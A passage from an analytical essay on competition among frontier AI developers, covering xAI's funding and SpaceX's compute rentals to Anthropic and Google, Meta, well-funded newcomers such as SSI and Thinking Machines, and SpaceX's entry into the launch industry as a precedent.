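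The theorem therefore applies best to another closed laboratory that hires from the same few employers and sells general-purpose models to the same customers. Such a company can be a good investment and still add little or nothing to the total, so investors' willingness to fund it is poor evidence that the world needs it. Even more companies may enter if investors overestimate their chances or are willing to accept losses. But none of the published estimates supports a particular number of companies, and the seven and three in the example were chosen only for convenience.

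Too many companies can enter without too many reaching the frontier. Mankiw and Whinston assume that every company that pays the entry cost gets an equally good product. Suppose instead that only one entrant in four succeeds and the rest lose their $10 billion. Eleven companies would then enter, but on average fewer than three would reach the market. Customers would have about as many suppliers as they should, the public would face about as many dangerous developers as in the three-company case, and almost all the waste would be money spent on failed attempts.

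## Can money buy a place at the frontier? The record of xAI

If capital alone could win a lasting place at the frontier, xAI should have one. Elon Musk founded the company in 2023, and it has not faced the shortage of money that usually keeps newcomers from the frontier. It announced funding rounds of $6 billion in May 2024, another $6 billion that December, $10 billion in mid-2025 (half of it debt) and $20 billion in January 2026. The total of $42 billion in under two years is about eight times what OpenAI and Anthropic together had raised by the time ChatGPT came out. In February 2026, xAI became part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, which sold about $75 billion of shares to the public in June.

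### Two years to the top

xAI's fastest progress was in hardware. SpaceX reports in the prospectus for that share sale, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that it took 122 days to switch on the first cluster of chips at Colossus, its data center in Memphis, and 91 days for the first cluster at Colossus II. It compares these times with an industry benchmark of about two years for a new 100-megawatt data center. The comparison favors xAI because Colossus was put in an existing factory and the times cover only the first cluster at each site. But capacity also grew quickly afterward, from 0.4 gigawatts in June 2025 to 1 gigawatt in March 2026 and 1.4 gigawatts in June, according to Space Daily's *SpaceX spent $15.8 billion building AI compute infrastructure in just three months* (2026).

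xAI released its first model, Grok-1, in November 2023, and a year later the company was among Korinek and Vipra's top four developers. In July 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, ranked Grok 4 first. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed it about four weeks later. Grok 4.1 took first place on LM Arena in November 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 replaced it the next day.

SpaceX points out in the prospectus that Grok reached frontier-level scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-written science questions, sooner after its first release than other leading developers' models did. Some of that speed came from starting late. By 2025 xAI could hire people who had already built such models elsewhere, and it knew from OpenAI's o1 that training a model to reason was worth the expense. But many other companies could also learn from the leaders, and very few of them reached the top of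 a ranking.

xAI has found it harder to stay at the frontier than to reach it. Its capacity more than tripled in the year after June 2025, while Grok's standing slipped. On November 10, 2026, Musk said that Grok 4.8, which xAI had not yet released, was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, according to International Business Times UK. Anthropic had released a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2, a day earlier. Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.2 first, and OpenAI held second place that month. Musk predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months. SpaceX was already training Grok 5 in June, so even if he is right, it will have taken more than half a year to pass a model that Anthropic has already surpassed.

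### The accounts after the merger

SpaceX reports its AI business as a separate segment, which makes xAI's finances much easier to follow than they were when it was private.

| Period | AI revenue | Operating profit or loss | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $3.20bn | −$6.36bn | $12.73bn |
| First quarter of 2026 | $0.82bn | −$2.47bn | $7.72bn |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $2.56bn | −$1.26bn | $15.83bn |
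| Third quarter of 2026 | $7.56bn | about +$1bn (estimate) | $16.44bn |

The first two rows come from the prospectus. Space Daily took the second-quarter figures from SpaceX's quarterly filing, and EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) did the same for third-quarter revenue and capital spending. The third-quarter profit estimate is SpaceX's total operating profit minus the results of its other businesses. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) puts the total at $2.79 billion. Starlink, the satellite internet business, and related services made $2.37 billion. If the rocket business lost about $0.5 billion, as it had in the second quarter, the AI segment made roughly $1 billion.

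The segment also includes the social network X, whose advertising brought in $538 million in the third quarter, so its revenue and losses are not Grok's alone. Capital spending overstates how much hardware the segment used up in any one period. In the second quarter, SpaceX spent $15.83 billion on AI capital projects but recorded $1.89 billion of depreciation and amortisation in the segment.

That distinction matters for judging whether xAI had more computing power to use than its rivals. SpaceX looks like the bigger spender in cash terms, with AI capital spending of $12.7 billion in 2025 compared with Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense of $7.3 billion. But Anthropic is ahead when we compare what each company used up. Its expense averaged about $4.5 billion a quarter in the first half of 2026, more than twice SpaceX's depreciation, though part of the difference is the profit that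 Anthropic's landlords make. xAI's record therefore can't show that a company using more compute than Anthropic would still have fallen behind.

Few other newcomers could have paid for this. Starlink "is effectively subsidizing" xAI's spending, according to Morningstar's *6 Charts on SpaceX's Pre-IPO Financials*. But Starlink's segment made only $4.4 billion in 2025, about a third of the AI segment's capital spending. Most of the rest has to come from investors and lenders. SpaceX expected to keep $74.4 billion from its share sale after fees, which would cover four and a half quarters of AI capital spending at the latest rate. Gerut cites analysts' forecasts that SpaceX's debt will grow from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029.

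Musk can also keep spending when other shareholders would rather stop, because he holds about 82% of the votes (according to the prospectus). Fortune (2026) reported that by August the shares had lost roughly half their value since their June peak, partly because of worries about capital spending. The average neolab, by contrast, has $790 million and investors who can refuse to fund the next round.

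### Renting machines to rivals

In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent about 325,000 Nvidia chips across Colossus and Colossus II to Anthropic. Weeks later, it agreed to rent about 110,000 to Google. According to The Next Web, Google described its share as bridge capacity to meet demand for Gemini Enterprise, its AI service for businesses. The prospectus doesn't limit Anthropic's use in this way and describes the equipment as built for AI work in general, so Anthropic can presumably use it to train models as well as serve customers.

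| | Anthropic, terms in June | Anthropic, terms in October | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment | $1.25bn | about $3.1bn from December 2026 | $0.92bn from October 2026 |
| End date | May 2029 | 2029 | June 2029 |
| Earliest 90-day notice | about August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other | after the first year |

The October terms come from Anthropic's share prospectus. 杨, in *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光，Anthropic每月付款逾30亿美元，Q3营收占比超1/3*, puts the full commitment at up to $120.5 billion, compared with about $45 billion under the June terms. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the two companies' disclosures and found that the right to leave remained but started later. Chowdhry, in *SpaceX*, relies on a CNBC report for Google's notice period.

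Anthropic's original price works out to about $5.30 per chip-hour, and Google's to about $11.50. Newer chips may explain the difference. Both prices are far above the $2 used in earlier examples, which suggests that chips are scarce. If each of Anthropic's 325,000 chips cost $40,000 with its server, the hardware cost $13 billion, and $15 billion a year in rent would repay that in about ten months, not counting electricity, buildings and staff. SpaceX's managers have claimed that new capacity pays for itself in less than a year, which is believable on these figures as long as the customers stay.

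The two original contracts may not run their full length. If they did, they would be worth about $75 billion, but SpaceX counted only $14.1 billion of contracted sales from the cloud agreements it signed in the second quarter, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX stock falls 8% as first earnings beat is overshadowed* (2026). The exit clauses probably explain the gap, since SpaceX can't count on payments that customers can avoid by leaving early.

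Rent nevertheless now makes up a large share of SpaceX's revenue. In the third quarter, 34.5% of the company's revenue came from a single AI customer, called "Customer B" in its filing. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic. That share comes to about $5 billion, or two-thirds of the AI segment's revenue. Google's monthly payments hadn't started yet.

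Apart from Anthropic's rent and X's advertising, the segment had about $2 billion in revenue in the quarter, including sales of Grok subscriptions and the coding tool Cursor. Anthropic's revenue, at more than $65 billion a year, is about eight times that annual rate. Without Anthropic's rent, and with the same hardware, the segment would have lost around $4 billion in the quarter instead of making $1 billion.

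### Has SpaceX left the race?

A company that rents chips to a rival expects to earn more from renting them out than from using them itself. The 325,000 chips in the first Anthropic agreement would draw about half a gigawatt, assuming roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip including cooling and networking. That is more than a third of SpaceX's capacity in June. Anthropic's monthly payment has since grown two and a half times. If xAI's researchers had known how to use that much computing power to build a model better than Claude, SpaceX would have had a strong reason to keep it.

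SpaceX denies that Grok is short of computing capacity. It wrote in the prospectus that it had enough for its own models and its customers', and it was training Grok 5 at Colossus II while Anthropic was moving in. Musk wrote that the short notice period was "our request, not Anthropic’s". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business*, explains that the clause lets SpaceX take the chips back if Grok suddenly needs them. SpaceX would lose a third of its revenue by doing so, and the option becomes less attractive each time the contract grows.

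The company is also still buying. Musk expects to have up to 10 gigawatts of computing power by the end of 2027, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). That is about seven times the capacity in June. SpaceX also bought Cursor in a deal that valued it at $60 billion, more than the AI segment's capital spending from the start of 2025 to September 2026, though the two sums aren't quite comparable because SpaceX paid in shares. It could have abandoned the deal for $10 billion in fees. But Cursor could provide two things that chips alone had not. SpaceX explained in its prospectus that programmers' work in Cursor produces data that can improve Grok, and that the tool would bring its models to more users.

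SpaceX is therefore still competing, but it has hedged. It earns money if Grok succeeds and also if Claude does, at least while Anthropic can't get enough chips elsewhere. It still counts as only one competitor, because renting computing capacity to Anthropic gives it no say over which models Anthropic builds or releases. It also has little reason to compete less hard against Anthropic, since the rent is a fixed sum, not a share of Anthropic's profits.

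Whether the arrangement eased the shortage depends on what was scarce. If Nvidia could make only so many chips and would have sold them all anyway, SpaceX kept them from other buyers and then passed them on at a higher price. If finished data centers with enough electricity were scarce, SpaceX added capacity that would otherwise have arrived a year or more later. Both were probably partly true. In either case, the chips went to two of the three companies already leading the field, which could afford the rent, so money that investors had put into a challenger strengthened the leaders.

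The contracts could also help enforce a safety agreement. If a lab broke the agreement, its supplier could withdraw computing power. This would be a better punishment than other labs skipping their own tests in retaliation, because it would hurt the offender without making anyone else's model more dangerous. But SpaceX could make the same threat in a commercial dispute, and Anthropic has other suppliers, including the cloud companies Nscale and Lambda. Anthropic can also give notice, and SpaceX would probably find it harder to replace the lost revenue than Anthropic would to replace the chips.

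### Meta, and what money can't hurry

xAI is only one company, and its troubles could come from how Musk ran it. Half of its twelve founders had left by February 2026. Meta is a useful second case because it was richer, older and under different management.

Meta had published strong open-weight models for years, but Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025. Two months later, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new superintelligence lab. Meta also offered some researchers pay packages worth more than $100 million. Its capital spending that year was about $72 billion, though much of the equipment also serves its advertising business and social networks. Unlike xAI, Meta could pay for nearly all of this from profits.

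By late 2026, Meta was probably within six months of the frontier but not among the three leaders. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in July it was also in talks to rent computing power to Anthropic, in a deal worth up to $10 billion over two years. Two of the richest challengers, xAI and Meta, were therefore renting out computing power or negotiating to do so.

xAI's experience fits Sutton's theory, in which extra spending on quality gives a company a lead only until rivals match it. xAI could outbuild competitors for a few months at a time, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could also raise tens of billions of dollars, and they already had more customers to help repay it.

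Some of the leaders' advantages also take time to build, whatever the budget. A newcomer can hire a few of the people who remember a leader's failed experiments, but not the whole group. Meta recruited individual researchers, who then had to learn to work together on unfamiliar systems. This explanation is plausible, but neither company's accounts can confirm it. Bad management or a few wrong technical choices would have produced much the same record, and a successful Grok 5 would weaken the explanation.

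A company doesn't need a lasting lead to count as a frontier competitor. Money took xAI from nothing to the top of an independent ranking in a little over two years, and has kept it close enough to the frontier that an agreement to withhold a dangerous capability would need Musk's signature. But xAI needed $42 billion in private funding to get there and stay near, then a profitable satellite business and one of the largest share sales in history to keep going. Only a handful of backers could finance another attempt on that scale, however many investors are willing to pay for a first round.

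## What has become of companies funded before they had a product

xAI released a model within a year of its founding and raised most of its money afterward. Other newcomers raised a billion dollars or more with little or nothing to sell. Safe Superintelligence (SSI) did so in 2024 and Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, and two younger companies, Mirendil and Discovery Loop, announced similar sums in the past month. If abundant capital adds competitors at the frontier, some of them should come from this group.

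### Safe Superintelligence

SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024, three months after its founding, at a valuation of $5 billion. In April 2025 it raised $2 billion at $32 billion. It published no research in its first two years, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), and its website offered little more than a mission statement and a way to apply for jobs.

In July 2026 Nvidia bought a stake in SSI, Ilya Sutskever's AI startup, for a sum that neither company disclosed. *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever's AI startup, source says* (Seetharaman, 2026) attributes the $5 billion figure to one person briefed on the deal. That would bring SSI's total funding to $8 billion, although a month later *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, 2026) put the total at $7 billion.

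SSI expects Nvidia's investment to multiply its computing power by ten within a year (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). If Anthropic, one of the leaders, spends four times as much on compute in that year and each dollar buys 49% more performance, its computing power will grow about sixfold, and SSI would narrow the gap by a factor of only 1.7. At $40,000 per chip, servers included, $5 billion buys 125,000 chips, well under half the 325,000 that Anthropic rents from SpaceX under their first agreement.

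Sutskever thinks such comparisons exaggerate the difference. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he pointed out that the big labs use much of their computing power to serve customers, while SSI can devote its own to research. He is partly right, since Epoch AI estimates that serving users took 40% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. But that still left $4.1 billion for research that year, more than SSI had raised in total by the time of the interview.

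SSI may also be trying something different enough that its computing power is a poor guide to its prospects. *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026) explains that Sutskever sees diminishing returns from making language models larger and wants a method that copes better with unfamiliar situations, as people do. SSI could overtake richer companies if he finds one, but otherwise it will have spent its money without producing a good conventional model or gaining experience in building one.

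### Does having no product relieve the pressure?

SSI's founders presented the lack of a product partly as a safety measure. They planned to build a safe superintelligence with no intermediate products and no short-term commercial pressure. Without a product, SSI can't lose customers to a rival's better model or lose revenue by testing for longer. It also has no released model for followers to distil.

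This does protect SSI from the pressure to ship something next month. I doubt that it protects SSI from the pressure to be first.

A company working only on superintelligence may earn nothing if someone else builds it first, whereas a company with products can still make money in second place.

Suppose a lab has a 30% chance of being first, and six months of extra safety work would lower that to 20%. If the lab has no products and its entire value depends on being first, the delay would cut that value by a third. If half its value comes from selling ordinary models, whoever wins, the delay would cut its value by a sixth. The lab without products would face less pressure for years, but more near the end of the race, when haste could do the most damage.

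SSI also has no revenue, so it depends entirely on investors and will need more money from them when it outgrows its new chips. According to 余, Nvidia had rare access to SSI's secret research, and an investor who can see the work can press for faster progress. Rivals also want its staff. Meta tried to buy SSI in 2025, and when Sutskever refused, it hired SSI's chief executive, Daniel Gross.

Secrecy also carries a safety risk, because customers and outside researchers find faults that a developer misses. Sutskever told Patel that SSI might release something earlier than planned, partly because the world would benefit from seeing powerful AI at work. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said that SSI planned to release its first model that month. Martin Casado, a partner at SSI's backer Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that he had access to an unnamed model that would be the year's most important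 release, though an investor's praise is weak evidence of what a model can do. 机器之心 connected the two statements, but SSI had announced no release by August 26.

### Thinking Machines

Thinking Machines, Murati's company, has been much more open about its work. It raised a $2 billion seed round in July 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion, and three months later it launched Tinker, a service for adapting AI models to a customer's own tasks. The models came from other companies, and the first ones offered included open-weight Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

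Thinking Machines Lab released the first model of its own, Inkling, in July 2026. It has 975 billion parameters and uses about 41 billion of them at a time. The company trained it on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. *Inkling* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026) describes the model as "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed" and recommends it as a base for customers to adapt.

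The company also published Inkling's position on Design Arena, where people compare web applications without knowing which model built them. Inkling scored 1,257, behind Claude Sonnet 5 at 1,333 and the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, at 1,275. If the scores work like chess ratings, people would prefer Claude's application to Inkling's about 61% of the time, and GLM-5.2's about 53% of the time. This is a respectable result for a first model, but it covers only one kind of work.

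Inkling 2 Small followed on November 5. It scored 31 on Artificial Analysis's overall index, compared with 13 for Inkling-Small, which had come out just over three months earlier. Artificial Analysis's *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) ranks it level with Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is far from Google's strongest model. Thinking Machines can evidently compete on price, since Inkling 2 Small cost $1.18 per task on the index, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, which scored similarly at a medium setting, cost $10.02.

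Artificial Analysis expected Inkling 2 Small to become the best open-weight model from outside China once Thinking Machines Lab released the weights, but Chinese models were still ahead. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026) compares it with four other models on six tests of coding and automated research. A Chinese model came first on every test, and Inkling 2 Small came second on four. On another test, which gave models ten hours to speed up code for AI chips, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved an average of 63 out of 69 tasks, compared with 60 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 54 for Inkling 2 Small.

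Since the best Chinese open-weight models are themselves about six months behind the leaders, Thinking Machines is probably further behind on general ability. It could still close the gap, because the name Inkling 2 Small suggests that a larger model may follow. But its next release, on November 20, was smaller. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) presents a model that runs on a laptop and solves 48.2% of problems on a software engineering test, compared with 72.1% for Inkling 2 Small.

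The company has had more trouble keeping its people. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder, left for Meta in October 2025, and two others, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Talks to raise money at a $50 billion valuation also fell through, according to an automatically written DoNews item, *Thinking Machines Lab以400亿美元估值融资50亿美元*.

In September, Andreessen Horowitz told its own investors that Thinking Machines was seeking $5 billion to $6 billion at a valuation of at least $40 billion, with Nvidia supplying about half the money (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*). The company was still preparing the round two months later, Стаценко reported, and had not announced its closing by early December. A $40 billion valuation would be more than three times the seed-round valuation, so investors haven't treated the departures or the modest rankings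 as failure.

Even $5 billion would cover only a small part of the company's plans. In March, Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced that it would deploy at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, starting in early 2027. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, a gigawatt can run about 670,000 chips. Renting that many at $2 an hour each would cost $11.7 billion a year, so the new round would pay for about five months. At the $5.30 an hour implied by Anthropic's original agreement with SpaceX, it would pay for about two months. Unless its revenue grows very quickly or Nvidia finances much of the hardware, the company will probably have to add the chips slowly.

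### Mirendil and Discovery Loop

The two newest companies have narrower aims. Mirendil raised $1 billion in November, in a round led by Kleiner Perkins and Clearlake Capital. It turned its cheaply trained base model into Fern, a coding model that can process up to 10 million tokens at once, enough for several days of an agent's work. The company's main product is Lor, a system in which hundreds of agents write code and run experiments for days at a time. Lor is in private testing, and Mirendil wants scientists and engineers to use it for AI research that now takes a large team.

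Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, founded Discovery Loop in August with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals, who had also worked at Google. Dean announced on December 2 that the company had raised $1.2 billion (*Our Seed Round*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *AI Startup Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026), the company will start with machine learning, chip design, materials and drugs, where computers can test many of the ideas.

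Discovery Loop's agents run experiments on the company's own models and infrastructure, then use the results to improve them. Dean reports more than 5,000 of these cycles and says staff productivity is at least ten times what the founders have seen elsewhere. He doesn't explain how the company measured this. If the tenfold figure is right, its 43 people are as productive as 430 would be elsewhere, which is impressive for a company four months old but still small compared with a leading developer's workforce.

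| Company | Money raised | Compute | Models | Distance from the frontier | Present aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | $7bn–$8bn | Tenfold increase planned by July 2027 | None released by late August 2026 | Unknown | Superintelligence |
| Thinking Machines | $2bn, plus an undisclosed sum from Nvidia; seeking $5bn more | At least 1 gigawatt planned, starting in early 2027 | Inkling family, since July 2026 | Probably more than six months | General models that customers can adapt |
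| Mirendil | $1bn in its latest round | Total undisclosed | Mirendil-Base and Fern | Unclear | Tools for AI research |
| Discovery Loop | $1.2bn | Undisclosed | None announced | Unknown | AI for machine learning, science and engineering |

One of the leaders, spending $45 billion a year on compute, would spend SSI's $8 billion in about nine weeks. At that rate, Discovery Loop's money would last ten days and Mirendil's eight days. The known sums for all four companies total about $12 billion, enough for just over three months.

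Based on Epoch AI's cost trends, a company can match what the leaders did a year ago for about a tenth of what they now spend on training. If research takes 60% of a leader's compute budget, as it did at Anthropic in 2025, a company following this way would need roughly $2.7 billion for the first year. SSI can afford that, and so could Thinking Machines if its new round closes. But the cost would be 3.5 times larger in the second year, so both would soon have to raise more money or earn it.

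### Have they added competitors?

None of the four has yet shown that it is within six months of the frontier, but they are young. Anthropic took about three years to produce a model that topped a major ranking, and xAI about two. SSI is two and a half years old and Thinking Machines is not yet two, so neither is unusually late.

Companies funded earlier have had more time to show results. Anthropic raised about $700 million in 2021 and 2022, before it sold anything, and is now one of the three leaders. Mistral raised €105 million in 2023, when it was four weeks old. It is still independent and builds general-purpose models, but its Mistral Large 4 solved 50 of the 69 chip-code tasks, fewer than Inkling 2 Small. Adept raised $415 million to build agents that operate software, and Amazon hired its founders and much of its staff in 2024.

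Inflection AI came closer to the frontier than Adept did. In March 2024 it announced a model that nearly matched GPT-4 on tests the company chose, using 40% of the training compute. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft hired Inflection's founders and most of its staff. Inflection had a good model, but it couldn't keep going without a business to pay for the next one.

One leader out of four is much better than the 1% chance a long-shot investor might assume. But these companies are well known partly because they raised so much or did so well, and a list that included forgotten start-ups would show a lower success rate. Reaching the frontier was also far cheaper when Anthropic did it.

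The record so far suggests that most such companies will end up as specialists, suppliers or acquisitions. Mirendil and Discovery Loop each began with a speciality. Thinking Machines builds general models but sells them mainly for other companies to adapt. Of the four, only SSI has bet everything on reaching superintelligence itself.

A specialist in AI research can still make the race more dangerous. If Lor works as well as Mirendil hopes, every developer that buys it, including the leaders, could improve its models faster. Discovery Loop could use its own system to catch up with companies that have far more staff. Google has invested in Mirendil, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, has invested in Discovery Loop, so one of the leaders already has a financial interest in both.

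For a safety agreement, SSI's progress is the hardest of the four to judge. The leaders could test Thinking Machines' models to see how far behind it is, but SSI has released nothing to test. If they waited for SSI's first model before inviting it to join, the company might already have passed them.

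## How SpaceX entered the launch industry, and how far the comparison holds

Musk had already entered one industry that seemed too expensive for newcomers. He founded SpaceX in 2002, when a few large contractors built most of America's big rockets, and it now carries about four-fifths of the mass launched into orbit worldwide. People who expect a determined founder to break into frontier AI can cite SpaceX as a precedent, though it needed a good deal of public money and its success didn't leave the industry with many strong competitors.

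### Rockets before SpaceX

Congress passed the Commercial Space Launch Act in 1984 to encourage private rocket companies. *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services* (Hackler and Wright, 2014), a history published by NASA, recounts that the Space Shuttle kept carrying commercial satellites until the Challenger accident in 1986. President Reagan then banned them from the Shuttle, and the established aerospace companies went back to making rockets for private customers.

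By 2000, Boeing and Lockheed Martin dominated the American launch industry, with designs from military programs. The government often bought from such companies on "cost-plus" terms, paying the supplier's costs plus a fee. If a project ran over budget, the government covered the difference, so the supplier had little reason to economise.

New rockets looked prohibitively expensive to develop. NASA's studies in the 1990s estimated that developing a new reusable launcher would cost tens of billions of dollars, according to Zapata's *An Assessment of Cost Improvements in the NASA COTS/CRS Program*. NASA cancelled two experimental rocket planes, the X-33 and X-34, in 2001.

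### Two failures with more money

Andrew Beal, a Texas banker, spent $200 million of his own money on a large rocket before closing his company in October 2000, according to the Dallas Observer's *Love Rockets* (2001). His engineers had already built and tested several large engines, as Clark (2000) reported in *Beal Aerospace ceases work to build commercial rocket*.

In *Statement from Andrew Beal*, Beal (2000) mainly blamed subsidised competition for the closure of his launch company. Congress had just approved an initial $290 million for a program in which NASA would pay for one or two new launch systems. Beal expected these to compete to launch commercial satellites, and wrote that he would have stayed in business if the government had promised to keep them out of that market. He also faced possible liability for old pollution at Cape Canaveral's launch pads and needed the State Department's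 approval to launch from Guyana. This is a founder's own explanation of his failure, and he also admitted to cost overruns and delays. But the threat was real when he closed, even though NASA cancelled the program two years later.

Kistler Aerospace, which got further and lost more money, began work on a fully reusable rocket in the 1990s under George Mueller, who had run the Apollo program for NASA. SpaceNews reported that Kistler had raised more than $600 million by the time it filed for bankruptcy in 2003, after the Asian financial crisis and the September 11 attacks hurt its fundraising. It had built about 75% of the hardware by 2004 but thought it needed another $450 million to finish.

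NASA tried to help that year by offering Kistler a contract without competitive bidding. SpaceX, then two years old, protested to the government's auditors and won. A new owner revived Kistler as Rocketplane Kistler, and in August 2006 NASA chose it and SpaceX to develop cargo deliveries to the International Space Station. NASA required Rocketplane Kistler to raise $500 million privately by the following May. The company raised $300 million, and NASA ended the agreement in October 2007.

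Kistler complained that investors wouldn't commit while NASA refused to guarantee that it would buy any flights. The American mortgage crisis had also begun that summer. In 2011, a Wisconsin firm bought what was left of Kistler's assets at auction for $25,000. A failed AI company can sell its chips, but nobody had a use for Kistler's rocket, which was only three-quarters finished.

Beal and Kistler together raised about $800 million and put nothing into orbit. SpaceX spent less than $800 million from its founding through 2010, according to *Statement on Launch Costs from SpaceX CEO Elon Musk*. That paid for two kinds of rocket, a cargo spacecraft, three launch sites, a factory and seven launches.

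### Whose money SpaceX spent

Musk started SpaceX with money from PayPal, the payments company he had co-founded, which eBay bought in 2002 for $1.5 billion. By September 2008 he had put in about $120 million (Discover, *Internet Millionaire's Privately Funded Rocket Reaches Orbit*), less than Beal had lost.

SpaceX began with Falcon 1, a small rocket with a single main engine. Its first flight failed in March 2006. FlightGlobal reported that a control fault in the upper stage ended the second flight a year later, and that the two stages collided after separating on the third, in August 2008. The fourth flight reached orbit on September 28, 2008, eight weeks after the third failure.

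Before the third launch, Musk accepted $20 million from Founders Fund, a venture capital firm run by other PayPal founders, in case the rocket didn't reach orbit (Berger 2008, *PayPal Co-Founders Invest $20 Million in SpaceX*). SpaceX also received several million dollars from the Air Force and used an Army test range in the Marshall Islands, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

NASA began supporting SpaceX earlier than the usual story of a lone founder suggests. It signed a $278 million agreement with the company in August 2006, five months after the first Falcon 1 failed and two years before one succeeded. NASA later added $118 million for further tests and improvements. NASA paid only when SpaceX reached agreed milestones, three of which required SpaceX to show that it could raise its own share of the money.

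| Stage | Private money | Public money |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1, 2002–2008 | Most of about $90m in development costs | Several million dollars from the military, plus use of its range |
| Reserve for a third failure, August 2008 | $20m from Founders Fund | None |
| Falcon 9 and the Dragon cargo spacecraft, 2006–2012 | About $454m from SpaceX | $396m from NASA |
| Cargo contract, from December 2008 | SpaceX covers any overruns | About $1.6bn for 12 flights |

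NASA paid 47% of the cost of its joint program with SpaceX. SpaceX's 53% share may have included advance payments from launch customers as well as investors' money. NASA awarded SpaceX the cargo contract three months after Falcon 1's success and nearly two years before Dragon first flew. The contract price averaged $133 million per flight.

NASA also gave technical help that doesn't appear in the table. Its researchers had invented the material on which SpaceX based Dragon's heat shield, and Shuttle crews tested Dragon's docking sensor on two flights. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said that without NASA's support the company would probably be "limping instead of running".

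Falcon 1 was mostly its founder's project, but Falcon 9, the rocket that changed the industry, was a joint project with the government. Beal had predicted that no private launch industry could exist while NASA chose and subsidised launch systems, but SpaceX built one partly because NASA chose it.

### How much cheaper was Falcon 9?

SpaceX said it had spent about $300 million developing Falcon 9 and $90 million on Falcon 1, some of which contributed to the larger rocket. NASA verified these costs, then used a computer model to estimate what it would have paid for Falcon 9. The model predicts costs from the weight and type of each component and has settings for how the project is managed.

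NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) gives four cost estimates. The last column of the table below compares each with the $390 million that SpaceX spent on both rockets.

| Estimate | Cost in 2010 dollars | Multiple of SpaceX's spending |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate, traditional NASA methods | $3,977m | 10.2 |
| First estimate, more commercial methods | $1,695m | 4.3 |
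| Revised estimate, cost-plus contract | $1,383m | 3.5 |
| Revised estimate, fixed-price contract | $443m | 1.1 |

The claim that SpaceX did the job for a tenth of the price is based on the first row. NASA staff later visited SpaceX and found that some of the original inputs were wrong. They corrected the weights, gave more credit for parts taken from Falcon 1 or bought off the shelf, and added a second test rocket. The revised cost-plus estimate is about a third of the original $3,977 million.

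The revised cost-plus estimate includes $483 million for the contractor's fee, program support and a reserve for unexpected costs, all of which the revised fixed-price estimate leaves out. These items account for just over half of the $939 million gap between the two estimates. Most of the rest comes from the model's assumptions that a fixed-price project has little government oversight, stable requirements and an efficient team.

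Those settings assume much of the conclusion, because they lower the estimate for an efficient team without explaining why SpaceX's team was efficient. NASA chose them after learning what SpaceX had spent, and it acknowledged elsewhere that the model's database contained no commercial projects. The $443 million figure is therefore weak evidence that the model could have predicted SpaceX's costs. The revised cost-plus figure is a better guide than the original, and it suggests that SpaceX spent somewhat less than a third of what a conventional program would have cost.

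SpaceX credited its low costs to a small workforce, limited use of subcontractors and economical use of infrastructure. It estimated that every dollar paid to a subcontractor cost $3 to $5 because of overhead and profit at each level. It also used ordinary parts where it could, such as a modified bathroom-stall latch to close Dragon's cargo lockers.

### One concentrated market replaced by another

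Jones (2018), in *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost*, calculated that the Shuttle cost $54,500 per kilogram to low Earth orbit, while Falcon 9's advertised price was $2,720. This twentyfold difference somewhat overstates the saving, because the Shuttle also carried astronauts and brought them home. Zapata estimated that delivering cargo to the space station cost NASA $89,000 per kilogram with SpaceX and $272,000 with the Shuttle, which is still a large saving, at about threefold.

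SpaceX first landed a Falcon 9 booster in 2015, and by 2026 it had reflown a single booster 34 times, according to Tunguz. Customers haven't received all of the savings from reuse. SpaceX charged about $54 million for a flight in 2011 and about $74 million in 2026, New Space Economy reports, so the price has roughly kept pace with inflation. The rocket can now carry more, which lowers the price per kilogram for a customer who fills it. But once SpaceX was well ahead of its competitors, it had little reason to pass on the rest of the savings.

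The older launch companies responded by cutting their costs, as Jones noted in 2018. Boeing and Lockheed Martin, which had combined their rocket businesses in 2006, replaced their old rockets with the cheaper Vulcan, which first flew in 2024. Boeing had more trouble with fixed prices, losing $2 billion on its Starliner crew capsule. The Space Review notes that it was reportedly considering leaving commercial space.

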